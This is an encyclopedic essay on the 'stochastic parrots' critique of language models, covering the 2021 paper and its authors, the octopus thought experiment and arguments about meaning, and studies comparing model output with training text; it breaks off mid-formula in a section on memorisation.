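# The "stochastic parrots" critique of language models and its bearing on AI risk

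## What a language model is and what the 2021 paper said

"Stochastic parrot" is a critical name for a large language model, the kind of program at the core of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. "Stochastic" means involving chance. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper in which researchers in linguistics and AI ethics described such programs as stitching together pieces of text without reference to what the text means. People now use it for several different claims, some about how the programs work and some about who is responsible for their output. Many also conclude that a program that only remixes text cannot be very dangerous, so warnings from the companies that build such programs must be marketing or a bid for favourable regulation. Others reply that risk depends on what the systems do, how many people rely on them and how much money drives their development, regardless of how they work internally.

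### How a language model works

A language model takes in text, split into tokens that are usually words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible continuation. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the source of the phrase, defines a language model solely by its training task, as any system trained to predict how likely a token is given the text before or around it.

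Given the words "She put the kettle on to make some", a model might assign illustrative probabilities of 0.60 to "tea", 0.20 to "coffee" and 0.05 to "hot", and spread the remaining 0.15 over tens of thousands of other tokens. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. If the program draws "hot", the model will then assign most of the probability to "water" or "chocolate". The random draw makes the process stochastic and is one reason the same question can get different answers.

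The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and, at each position, compare its prediction with the token that comes next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the next token is "tea", the penalty is −ln 0.60, about 0.51; if it is "coffee", the penalty is −ln 0.20, about 1.61. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to make the right token slightly more probable, and the process repeats an enormous number of times. Any link between "kettle" and "tea" inside the model is there because it lowered the penalty, not because a developer wrote a rule about kettles.

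Older language models did this job by counting. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and an n-gram model estimates the next word from how often it followed the last few words, usually five or fewer, in the training text. With a window of three words, the model would use only "to make some", and its top candidate might well be "money". Transformers, which became the dominant design from about 2018, use far longer stretches of text, so the kettle would still affect the prediction, as would a remark two pages earlier that she cannot stand tea. Transformers also grew very fast. Bender and colleagues list, among others, Google's BERT (2019), with 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text; OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), with 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes; and Google's Switch-C (early 2021), with 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes.

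A model that has only been pretrained continues text. It may follow a question with three more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers address this with post-training. They train the model further on examples of instructions with good answers, then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which people or programs score the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from a person's preference between two answers or from an objective check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities now favour the kind of output that scored well rather than estimating what would come next on a web page. The 2021 paper was published before post-training became standard, and its description best fits a model that has only been pretrained.

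An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a code runner, to carry out tasks in many steps. The model outputs text in a format that an ordinary program recognises as a command. The program runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. When a user asks for a bug fix, an agent may run the tests, read the error message, edit a file and run the tests again, dozens of times.

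### Who wrote the paper, and what worried them

The joint first authors are Emily M. Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020. The third author is Angelina McMillan-Major, also at Washington, and the fourth, listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", is Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead. According to the acknowledgements, the paper had seven authors, and an employer made some of them remove their names. In the slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) names the other three as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

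Google wanted the authors to retract the paper or take its employees' names off it (Fast Company, *Timnit Gebru’s ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics*). Gebru refused and lost her job, though she says Google fired her and Google says she resigned. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told colleagues that the paper did not meet the company's bar for publication (MIT Technology Review, *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, 2020). In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, who had used software to search her emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru, and accused her of removing confidential documents and colleagues' private data (Kahn, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, 2021).

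"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" surveys the costs and harms of large language models and reports no experiment of its own. It begins with energy use and money. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against roughly 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That estimate is for a Transformer with neural architecture search, which automatically tries many designs, so it is not typical of a single training run. One training run of the basic version of BERT took about as much energy as a flight across America. With architecture search, a gain of 0.1 on BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, cost some $150,000 in computing. Bender and colleagues also warn that running a model could in the long run cost far more than training it. Their main complaint, though, is about who is harmed. The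 people of the Maldives are among the first to suffer from climate change, and nobody was building large models for their language, Dhivehi. High costs also shut poorer research groups out of the field.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also objects that training datasets had grown too large for anyone to know what was in them. It argues that a dataset's size does not make it diverse, because each step of collection favours the same people. Developers gathered GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, where a 2016 survey found that 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that 8.8 to 15% were women or girls. Filtering can make the imbalance worse. The makers of one large dataset removed every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex, and so lost pages from gay and transgender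 communities who use some of those words about themselves. A model also keeps the attitudes its training text had when it was collected, while social movements continue to change the language. The paper recommends that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as they can document.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also questions how the field spends its research effort. About 26% of the papers the authors sampled from leading language-technology conferences since 2018 cited BERT, and much of that work aimed to beat tests of language understanding. Other researchers had shown that models passed some of these tests by exploiting accidental cues, and that the models did worse when those cues were removed from the test data. The authors question whether such results teach the field anything about how to build a machine that understands language.

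Some of the paper's first readers called it one-sided. In an email described by MIT Technology Review, Dean complained that it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. The magazine, which had seen the draft, reported that it mentioned several such efforts but described them as insufficient. Bender responded to the charge of ignoring benefits in Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper*. She said that a language model is not itself an application, so nobody can weigh its risks against its benefits without knowing what people will use it for.

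### The passage that defines the phrase

The paper introduces the term "stochastic parrot" in its sixth section, to explain a further kind of harm. People who talk to each other share common ground, want to convey something and keep track of what the other person knows. They bring the same habits to any text in a language they speak, whoever or whatever produced it. Bender and colleagues argue that a language model produces text without any intention to communicate, any model of the world or any model of the reader's state of mind, and that readers supply the coherence they find in it. They describe a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities about how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

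Under the next heading, "Risks and Harms", the paper describes risks that follow from the mismatch between how the text reads and how it was produced. Models pick up stereotypes from their training text and repeat them to readers, and some of that output ends up in the training text of later models. Extremists can use models to fill a message board with invented sympathisers, so that a recruit feels surrounded by like-minded people; two researchers had already got GPT-3 to write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. Fluent wording also makes translation errors hard to notice. In the paper's example, a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, the site's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. In each case, the problem arises because readers take the text for the words of someone accountable for it.

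So the lack of understanding is a premise in the paper's argument about danger. The paper offers rather little support for that premise. It cites the results on accidental cues and a theoretical argument from earlier work by Bender and Alexander Koller, whose best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable.

### What people mean by the phrase

Readers have taken the phrase in at least four ways, and these differ a good deal in whether any evidence could count against them.

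The crudest reading is that the model copies its output from the training text, which anyone with access to that text can check by searching it. Models do memorise some passages and can reproduce them, and Bender and colleagues treat this as a separate risk. Other researchers had extracted personal information from a model, and larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones. But Bender and colleagues define the parrot in terms of combining pieces, which gives a looser reading, the recombination claim, that a model's output is only a remix of its training text. Nobody can test this claim without specifying how long the pieces are, because all writing, including people's, is a remix of single words, while reusing whole pages is plain copying.

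Others mean that the output follows shallow statistics about which words tend to occur together. This is literally true of an n-gram model, and "haphazardly stitching" does sound like one, although the paper distinguishes Transformers from n-gram models. Every language model turns a context into probabilities for a token, but a modern model can't do this by looking up counts in a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1,000 possible contexts of 1,000 tokens, or about 10^4,699, while GPT-3 has fewer than 10^12 parameters. Almost any context of that length is new to the model, so the model must compute the probabilities by some procedure that generalizes from other contexts. That procedure could rely on a collection of surface cues. It could also involve a world model, an internal representation of how some part of the world fits together or changes. Evidence could refute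 the shallow-statistics reading, because researchers can look for such representations inside a model and can try the model on tasks unlike anything in its training text, where surface cues alone should fail.

The claim that a model has no access to meaning is harder to assess because it depends on what "meaning" means. The argument is that a language pairs forms with meanings and the training data contain only forms, so the model never gets the meanings. If "meaning" is grounding, a connection between words and things outside language such as objects, actions or test results, then facts about a particular system bear on the claim. An agent that runs code and gets back an error message seems to have some connection of this kind. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), who went through the defining passage sentence by sentence, is not persuaded by such cases. He grants that a model with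 a live timetable can confirm that a train has left, but argues that the state of the train still reaches it as text. He has more doubts about the paper's statement that no model of the reader's state of mind lies behind the text, because an industry now tunes these systems to an imagined reader through human feedback. If "meaning" instead requires an intention to communicate or an inner life, no output could settle the matter, because the definition rules out outputs as evidence.

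The remaining reading is that nobody is responsible for what the model puts out. Better models cannot refute this, because nobody could hold a model to its word even if it never made a mistake. A change in law or business practice could. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues suggest asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, has accountability for the truth of the output. A company that accepted liability for its chatbot's statements would at least change the answer for that chatbot. Salvaggio's working definition of a stochastic parrot, a system that produces fluent text with no informed intention and without accountability, leans towards this reading.

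People also use the phrase to make other claims about language models. Some say that a model cannot learn anything new after training, which was doubtful even in 2021, since GPT-3 could already learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Some say that models have no goals. Observers can test this if a goal means a pattern of behaviour that persists across situations, but not if it means a "genuine" goal in some further sense. Others say that models lack consciousness, but there is no agreed test for that.

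The phrase "stochastic parrots" covers all of these claims, so arguments about it easily go wrong. A study in which models solve problems far from anything in their training text is evidence against the claim that they rely on shallow statistics, but it has no bearing on accountability. A critic who answers such a study with "but nobody is responsible for the output" has changed the subject, perhaps without noticing. Defenders of the technology make the same mistake when they treat proof that models do more than copy as a reply to the whole 2021 paper, because most of the paper's arguments would still hold.

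### What the authors have said since

Bender explained the phrase "stochastic parrot" in an October 2024 interview, published in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025). By then the American Dialect Society had made it the AI-related word of the year for 2023, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". Bender objects to that use because she finds it dehumanising to apply the phrase to people. She says it is no insult to a language model, "because it's just a description". She slightly regrets the reference to the bird, since real parrots surely have inner lives of some kind, and would now stress the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding. When her interviewer suggested that the models produce new text all the time, she replied that "stochastic" means the model parrots things back, but not verbatim.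 On her reading, the fact that a model's sentences are new is therefore not evidence against the claim.

Even if the phrase is a description, evidence can still show that it is wrong. In the same interview, Bender takes the phrase to mean that a language model handles only the form of language, that it has no inner life, and that it gets things right only by chance. People can test the last claim by checking how often the models are right.

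In the interview, Bender recalls that in late 2020 the authors felt they were "on thin ice" with this part of the paper, because hardly anyone was using language models to generate text for others to read. Most models worked inside larger systems. A speech recogniser, for instance, would produce several possible transcripts, and the language model would pick the most likely one. The harms from fluent text without an author were therefore largely a forecast. Generating text for people to read has since become the main use of language models.

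Bender and Mitchell each published an update in 2026, as Salvaggio notes. Mitchell writes that "stochastic parrot" refers to language models and not to AI systems, a distinction that matters for any argument about risk. A product such as ChatGPT contains a language model, but also search, tools, filters and other software. Mitchell also explains that people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that a fluent program must be intelligent, and that she wanted a name for this error. Salvaggio has made a similar move in *on flocks*, a post in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, where he prefers the term "stochastic flocks" when discussing agents.

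Bender's other recent writing criticizes the broader term "AI". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to come. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, advise writers to describe a system by what people build it or use it to do, and to assign agency to the people. This advice fits the reading of the parrot metaphor as a point about responsibility, because if the people who build and use a system are the only agents, any blame for what it does must fall on them.

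### From "it is a parrot" to "it is not dangerous"

Many readers now conclude that a language model cannot do much harm because it only recombines text without understanding it, an inference the paper did not make. Bender had rejected that conclusion before the paper was out. She told Tech Brew that the models do not understand language, but that "it's not a harmless game", because there are real dangers in using them. Gebru still holds that the models lack understanding and that using them is dangerous. In November 2026 she appeared on the podcast of the journalist Gil Duran, who asks whether talk of a godlike superintelligence is a marketing scheme. Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, presents her as exposing devastating environmental damage from data centres.

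The step needs a second premise, that something which recombines text without understanding it cannot cause serious harm. Bender and colleagues never assert this, and the man whom police arrested over "good morning" is a counterexample. They do encourage the inference a little, since they hope that a clear view of what the models cannot do will reduce hype about their abilities. Their paper also doesn't cover the harms in the industry's gravest warnings, such as an agent that breaks into computers or a system that its developers can no longer control. Someone can accept every harm the paper lists and still doubt those. But that doubt rests on a view about what present and future systems can do, and such a view doesn't follow from a description of how a language model strings words together.

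## Arguments from the theory of meaning

The 2021 paper took its claim that language models have no access to meaning from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural-language understanding), a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. Other researchers had written that models such as BERT could "understand" or "comprehend" text, and Bender and Koller thought this loose wording contributed to hype in the press. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what the language means. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of a speaker's mouth.

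### The octopus and the bear

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English at first and cannot visit either island, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts B off and answers in B's place.

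The octopus can handle small talk. In the version that Bender (2023) gives in *ChatGP-why*, the slides for a talk, A admires the sunset and gets a reply about lava lamps. Next, A builds a coconut catapult and sends instructions for making one. The octopus has never encountered a coconut or a catapult and has nothing useful to add, but "Cool idea! Great job!" may well satisfy A, since it is A who makes sense of the reply. The last exchange is harder to fake. A is running from an angry bear with only a couple of sticks and asks what to do. When Bender and Koller gave A's plea to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, one of its replies was "You're not going to get away with this!"

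The octopus story resembles John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book to turn Chinese questions into fluent Chinese answers. Searle concludes that handling symbols by rule is not enough for understanding. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) presents the octopus as the same reasoning applied to language models. But Searle's conclusion has no consequences for behaviour, because his room gives perfect answers, whereas the octopus is eventually exposed by its replies. *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020), an essay on the dispute, reports that Koller accepted this reading in an online discussion of the paper and agreed that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose a learner that had seen only form.

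### The argument step by step

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers use language to get across. E × I contains every possible pairing of an expression with an intent, and M contains the pairings that hold. "It's cold in here" might pair with the intent to report the temperature and also with the intent to have someone shut a window. An expression also has a standing meaning, which stays the same in every context, and a listener combines it with the situation to work out the intent.

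1. The meaning of an expression is its pairing with communicative intents, and those intents are about something outside language.
2. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it, in its context.
3. A language model trains on expressions alone. Its data contain neither the intents nor the things they are about.
4. A learner that meets only expressions cannot work out which intents they pair with.
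5. So a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it trains on.
6. A system that has not learned meaning will fail some sufficiently sensitive test of its behaviour.

Gyges objects in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that Bender and Koller's definition of meaning already contains their conclusion. If meaning has to involve something outside language, and the training data are all language, then the model does not learn meaning, and no observation could show otherwise. This is a fair complaint about how Bender and Koller use the word "meaning", but it does not address the premise that a learner cannot infer the intents behind a body of text from the text itself. That premise is a claim about learning, and it may be false, because statisticians often infer hidden quantities from observed ones.

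Michael's example is the hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which an unseen state changes from step to step and each state makes some observations more likely than others. An algorithm can sometimes recover the states, and the probabilities of moving between them, from the observations alone. It cannot recover the states' names, but that missing information can be small. Ten names can be assigned to ten states in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, so picking the right assignment takes about 22 bits, while the probabilities of moving between the states come to 90 independent numbers, or 720 bits at 8 bits each. Michael admits that the algorithm gets a lot of help, because it starts with the right kind of model. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think that the same sort of inference can be made from text, because people's concepts shaped what they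 wrote, much as gravity shapes the moon's path, and one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of that path.

Michael then returns to the octopus, supposing that it has learned from the cable where every colour word falls on the scales from light to dark, from warm to cool and from saturated to washed out, but has no idea what any of those six qualities looks like. It comes ashore and A shows it an example of each. The octopus can now use "lavender" correctly, though nobody has ever shown it anything lavender. Michael says it learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land". Bender granted something close to this in the online discussion, saying that a learner with a "toe hold" outside language could combine it with the structure of the language and get a long way, at least in principle.

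A later thought experiment of Bender's shows why she insists on the toehold. A reader sits in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time but nobody to talk to. Someone has removed every document that contains pictures or any language other than Thai. The reader can count recurring strings and guess which ones are grammatical particles, or look for the translation of a familiar book. Bender argues that only strategies that bring in outside information work. That seems right, but very little may be enough. Piantadosi and Hill cite a program that matched the words of two languages by how the words in each relate to one another, with no prior information about which words corresponded. A reader who knows English could, in principle, start to decipher Thai that way.

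Bender also appeals to research on infants, who do not learn a language from television or radio alone and learn words faster when they and a caregiver attend to the same thing. Because these findings are about children, they leave open whether a very different learner, given far more words than any child hears, could learn a language in another way.

### Code that nobody runs

A programming language makes a cleaner test than English because a program has a clear meaning, which is what it does when a computer runs it. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. Someone then asks the model to execute a program and give the result. Bender and Koller consider this impossible because nothing in the form of the code shows how to execute it.

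Other researchers pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which check other code. For example, `assertEquals(twice(7), 14)` checks that a doubling function returns 14 when given 7. Bender and Koller conceded that such tests are "a weak form of interaction data", from which a learner could conceivably pick up the meaning of Java. But they said the developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret the tests, and that the learner would then have partial grounding as well as form.

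Michael doubts that the learner needs special equipment. A model that predicts the next token will eventually have to continue the text `assertEquals(twice(7),`. It lowers its penalty by putting a high probability on 14, and the reliable way to do that across many different functions is to compute what each one returns, so executing code becomes part of predicting text. But Michael also notes that programmers choose which cases to test. If they favour small round numbers, for example, a model may learn their habits instead of the rules of Java, and the text alone may not be enough to separate the two.

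Bender and Koller's concession applies to more than Java. They accept that a model given some kind of grounding data could conceivably learn meaning, to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. One of their examples is a dataset in which people have labelled how the meanings of two sentences are related. Their thesis therefore applies only to systems trained on form alone.

### Other accounts of meaning

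Piantadosi and Hill reject Bender and Koller's assumption that words get their meaning from a link to something outside language. They argue that "justice" and "wit" have no object to point at, and that people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. Even a postage stamp has no fixed look. People who know the term would accept a stamp that was made of clear glass, was larger than a house or existed only as a barcode. All of these would have the same role, since someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory. On this theory, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, in the way that f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration even for people who could not say what a force ultimately is. Reference is then an optional part of a word's role.

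If this is right, nobody can tell from a model's training data or design whether it has meanings. Researchers would have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. Gyges cites work of this kind, in which networks trained on text and networks trained on images come to represent things alike. Piantadosi and Hill expect that models already share part of what gives human concepts their meaning but lack other parts, such as what things look like and the goals that drive people's use of words. They add that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning.

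That criticism is correct, though the stamps and accordions don't prove the opposite. Someone who reasons about justice has usually experienced some unfairness, and such experiences may support the rest of the web. Relations alone can also leave a meaning undetermined. In logic, swapping TRUE and FALSE throughout the rules for AND turns them into the rules for OR, and vice versa. A learner who knew only how these four symbols combine could not tell which one was AND, but a single example from outside would settle it. Roles may therefore determine most of a term's meaning, but not all of it.

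In *You Are Not a Parrot*, a magazine profile of Bender, Weil (2023) quotes Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, as proposing that a word's meaning is just a description of the contexts in which it appears. Language models learn about those contexts, so they learn meaning by Manning's definition but not by Bender's, without any disagreement about what the models do. When Weil asked Manning how he defines meaning, he said he found that difficult.

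Some philosophers accept that meaning involves reference but deny that each speaker has to supply it. Hilary Putnam asked whether an ant that happened to trace Winston Churchill's likeness in the sand had made a picture of him. As the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* recounts, Putnam thought most people would say no, because the ant would need to know about Churchill. A language model differs from the ant because its training text includes the name "Churchill" as used by people who met him or read about him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that this kind of history may be enough for a model's words to refer. They describe a man named Luke who reads a one-sentence article, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats it. The sentence is false, since it was Gödel who proved this, and Luke knows nothing else about Peano. He has still said something about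 Peano, because his use of the name traces back through other people's to the man himself. The words a model takes as input have the same kind of history.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that history alone does not settle what a word refers to. People have used "water" for H2O, but wherever they encountered H2O they also encountered oxygen, so oxygen is just as much a part of the word's history. Something else must explain why "water" does not mean oxygen. Deferring to experts helps little, because a chemist means one thing by "water" when she wants a warm bath for a reaction and another when she is studying isotopes. Ostertag also points out that Saul Kripke, on whose theory Mandelkern and Linzen draw, thought that anyone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Mandelkern and Linzen treat it as an open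 question whether a model can have such an intention, and other philosophers drop the requirement. The oxygen problem arises for human speakers too, so it defeats a quick argument that models refer without showing that they don't.

Specialists are also divided. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half of the language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Van Duijn and colleagues call the philosophical dispute partly a dispute about words.

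### Images, test results and proof checkers

Even on Bender and Koller's own definition, it is unclear which systems the argument covers. Gyges points out that developers have trained leading models on images as well as text since at least GPT-4 (2023), and later on audio and video. Reinforcement learning adds signals from code tests, proof checkers and people's ratings. Gyges argues that such models have access to meaning by the standard Bender and Koller applied to Java. In 2015, before the octopus thought experiment, researchers published programs that learned from pictures and their captions. Bender and colleagues could reply that their definition of a language model never covered these systems. Gyges allows for that reading, but it would also exclude today's leading models from the claim.

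These signals probably ground some words better than others. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, and for a term like "prime number" it is hard to see what contact with the world a mathematician has beyond what such a program provides. Gyges remarks that nobody learns group theory by touching a symmetry. Photographs help with "bear", where a proof checker does not, but they do little for "pain".

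Van Duijn and colleagues consider an agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it. They think this weakens the octopus argument because the words "delete" and "file" are now connected to an action and its result, a connection the octopus never had. But they share Salvaggio's reservation that the result mostly reaches the model as text, and they add that the result changes the model's parameters only if developers later train on records of such episodes. The model also has nothing physical at stake. They know of no study that tests whether acting like this changes a model's internal representations. Cheryl Chen, a philosopher at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not.

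Bender replied in 2026 that any understanding a system gains from such training is "extremely thin", and that readers still project meaning onto its text. Calling the understanding thin changes the argument of her paper with Koller, which held that form alone gives no access to meaning at all. A philosopher can defend the earlier claim without examining any particular model, but a definition cannot settle questions of degree, such as how thin a system's understanding is or whether it is growing.

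People projected a mind onto ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s, so a reader's feeling that a reply makes sense is weak evidence of understanding. Michael warns that sceptics can use this as an excuse to dismiss every result. The excuse fails when the output can be checked without interpretation. For example, whether a program written by a model passes its tests does not depend on what anyone projects onto it.

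### Answering for what is said

The social version of the critique does not depend on any theory of reference. Weil writes that people ordinarily assume speakers mean what they say and expect to live with the implications of their words. A witness who lies risks prison, and a friend who gives bad directions will face complaints. Synthetic text can enter a conversation without anyone who means it or expects to live with its implications. Bender thinks this also affects meaning, because accountability helps determine what a statement means. One of her conditions for using such text safely is that a person or an organisation clearly accepts accountability for the content.

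Improving language models cannot refute this version of the critique, because whether a speaker is answerable depends on the speaker's standing with other people, not on the text. Suppose a doctor and a model write the same correct paragraph about the dose of a drug. The doctor has a duty of care, can explain herself to a medical board and can lose her licence. None of this would be true of the model, even if it became ten times more accurate.

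Bender suggests that a language model used as a search engine is arguably more dangerous when it is right 95% of the time than 70%, presumably because people stop checking its answers. She also does not want models to be treated as speakers who can answer for what they say, since she thinks accountability should rest with people.

### From meaning to ability

Bender and Koller did draw one specific conclusion about what models could do. In an appendix, they showed GPT-2 failing at simple arithmetic and suggested that such problems were beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. The blogger Gwern Branwen found that GPT-3, released the same year, answered such questions correctly. With some coaxing, it also gave reasonable advice about the bear, though Michael suspects that it was partly reproducing guidance from the US National Park Service. Gyges adds a case from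 2023, when an early GPT-4, reportedly trained only on text, worked out how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It proposed arranging the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and laying the laptop on top of them.

Michael would not count these results against the octopus argument. He takes the story as an illustration of what a model's training data lacks, not as a test for models to pass, and Bender described it in much the same way at the time. On that reading, passing tests cannot refute the argument, because there could always be another test. But the argument then predicts very little. It implies that a system trained on form will fail some test, but nobody can work out from it which one, so it does not help anyone judge whether a model can break into a company's network.

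*From LLM to LDM* (Lakel, 2025) accepts the whole thesis but calls it a tautology, since it says only that an artificial intelligence is not a human one. Lakel is concerned with how societies should govern such systems, and sees the danger as "the risk of an agent that functions" rather than of a tool that breaks down. The charge of tautology is a little unfair to a paper written when researchers were describing good test scores as comprehension, but Lakel has a point about ability. Bender and Koller's definition of meaning and their premise about learning together imply that a system trained on text alone has no meaning. This limits what the system can do only if a task requires meaning in that sense, and simple arithmetic turned out not to. Stratos Idreos, a computer scientist at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that he expects specialised models to help find cures for rare diseases even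 if they do not know what a disease is. If he is right, not knowing what a disease is would not prevent a model from helping someone to spread one either.

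## Studies that compare model output with the training text

Researchers with access to a model's training text can test directly whether the model copies from it. They measure overlap at every length, from single words to whole passages, because the recombination claim does not specify how long the pieces are.

### Counting new runs of words

N-gram novelty is the share of a text's n-grams that do not occur in the training text. Suppose a model is trained on two sentences, "the parrot ate the seed" and "she signed the lease", and then writes "the parrot signed the lease". Of the four two-word sequences in that output, only "parrot signed" is absent from the training text, so its bigram novelty is 25%.

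| Length of run | Runs in the sentence | New runs | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 5 | none | 0% |
| 2 words | 4 | "parrot signed" | 25% |
| 3 words | 3 | "the parrot signed", "parrot signed the" | 67% |
| 4 words | 2 | both | 100% |

Novelty never falls as the runs get longer, because a run that contains a new run is itself new. In this example it reaches 100% at four words, even though the sentence only joins the first two words of one training sentence to the last three of the other. A high score therefore shows that a model did not copy long runs, but the model may still have joined short ones. People also reuse short phrases, so a model's score is hard to interpret without a score for human writing to compare it with.

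In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) compared the output of four models with their training text, using a set of tests they named RAVEN. Three of the models were trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and the fourth, GPT-2, on 7.7 billion words of web pages. Each model continued 1,000 openings from documents outside its training text, producing about 1,000 words for each. The original continuations of those documents served as the human baseline.

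McCoy and colleagues found that short runs of words in the models' output were less likely to be new, meaning absent from the training text, than those in human text. For the models trained on Wikipedia, 2 to 3% of two-word runs were new, against 6% in the human text, and 17 to 22% of three-word runs, against 31%. For runs longer than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text. In one model's output, 74% of sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had, and GPT-2 coined words such as "IKEA-ness". But GPT-2 also reproduced several training passages of more than 1,000 words. McCoy and colleagues suspect that models copy passages this long when they occur many times in the training text. Wikipedia has 159 formulaic articles about different years of the Boat Race, for example, and all three Wikipedia models reproduced a 100-word run that occurs 56 times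 in their training text.

Three years later, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, got almost the opposite result, with model text more novel than human text in short runs of tokens and less novel in long ones. They studied the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a 334-billion-token dataset. GPT-2's training text is about 3% as large. To search the Pile for runs of any length, they built an index, Rusty-DAWG, using an idea from genome indexing. In text from the largest Pythia model, 8% of two-token runs were new, against 5% in human text. For ten-token runs the figures were 93% for the model and 98% for people, and for 100-token runs they were 99% and 100%.

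Much of the disagreement about long runs probably comes from the choice of human text for comparison. McCoy and colleagues used documents held out from the same collection that the models trained on, and these may have near-copies in the training text. In the Pile, a quarter of the held-out documents share a run of 50 tokens with the training text, and 2.4% match it for their full 1,000 tokens. Against that baseline, the Pythia model's text also looked more novel than human text at every length. Merrill and colleagues therefore used Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the Pile was collected, which can't have leaked into it. In this fairer comparison, the model copies long runs somewhat more often than people produce them by chance or quotation.

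Merrill and colleagues suggest that the larger models and corpus may explain the difference for short runs. The sampling method probably also matters. The RAVEN tests sampled each word from the 40 most probable, whereas the main Rusty-DAWG test sampled from the whole vocabulary, which allows more unusual pairs. When Merrill and colleagues restricted the sampling, novelty fell below that of new human writing.

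Both studies count against the claim that models mostly copy. Even in the study that found less novelty, 93% of ten-token runs were new, and many of the rest came from software licences and standard opening lines of code. One 64-token piece of a licence occurs 45,000 times in the Pile. But larger Pythia models produced text that was less novel than that of smaller ones, so increasing model size does not by itself eliminate copying.

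New wording is also a poor indicator of new content, because nonsense is very novel in its wording too. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, collected 8,618 judgements from expert writers on expressions in human and AI text. About 91% of the expressions in the quarter with the most novel wording were not judged creative.

Copied content can also be hard to detect when its wording has changed. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that finds exact matches between a model's answer and trillions of tokens of training text within seconds. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on programs with renamed variables. Renaming doesn't change what a program does, but it broke the long matches into short ones that many documents share, and for snippets of more than about 15 tokens the true source often no longer ranked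 first. So although a search for exact matches can prove copying, finding none doesn't show that the output is original.

### Memorised passages

A second group of studies starts from a particular text and asks whether a model has memorised it. The usual test gives the model 50 tokens from a book and measures the probability that it will continue with exactly the next 50. This extraction probability is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token in turn:

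p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

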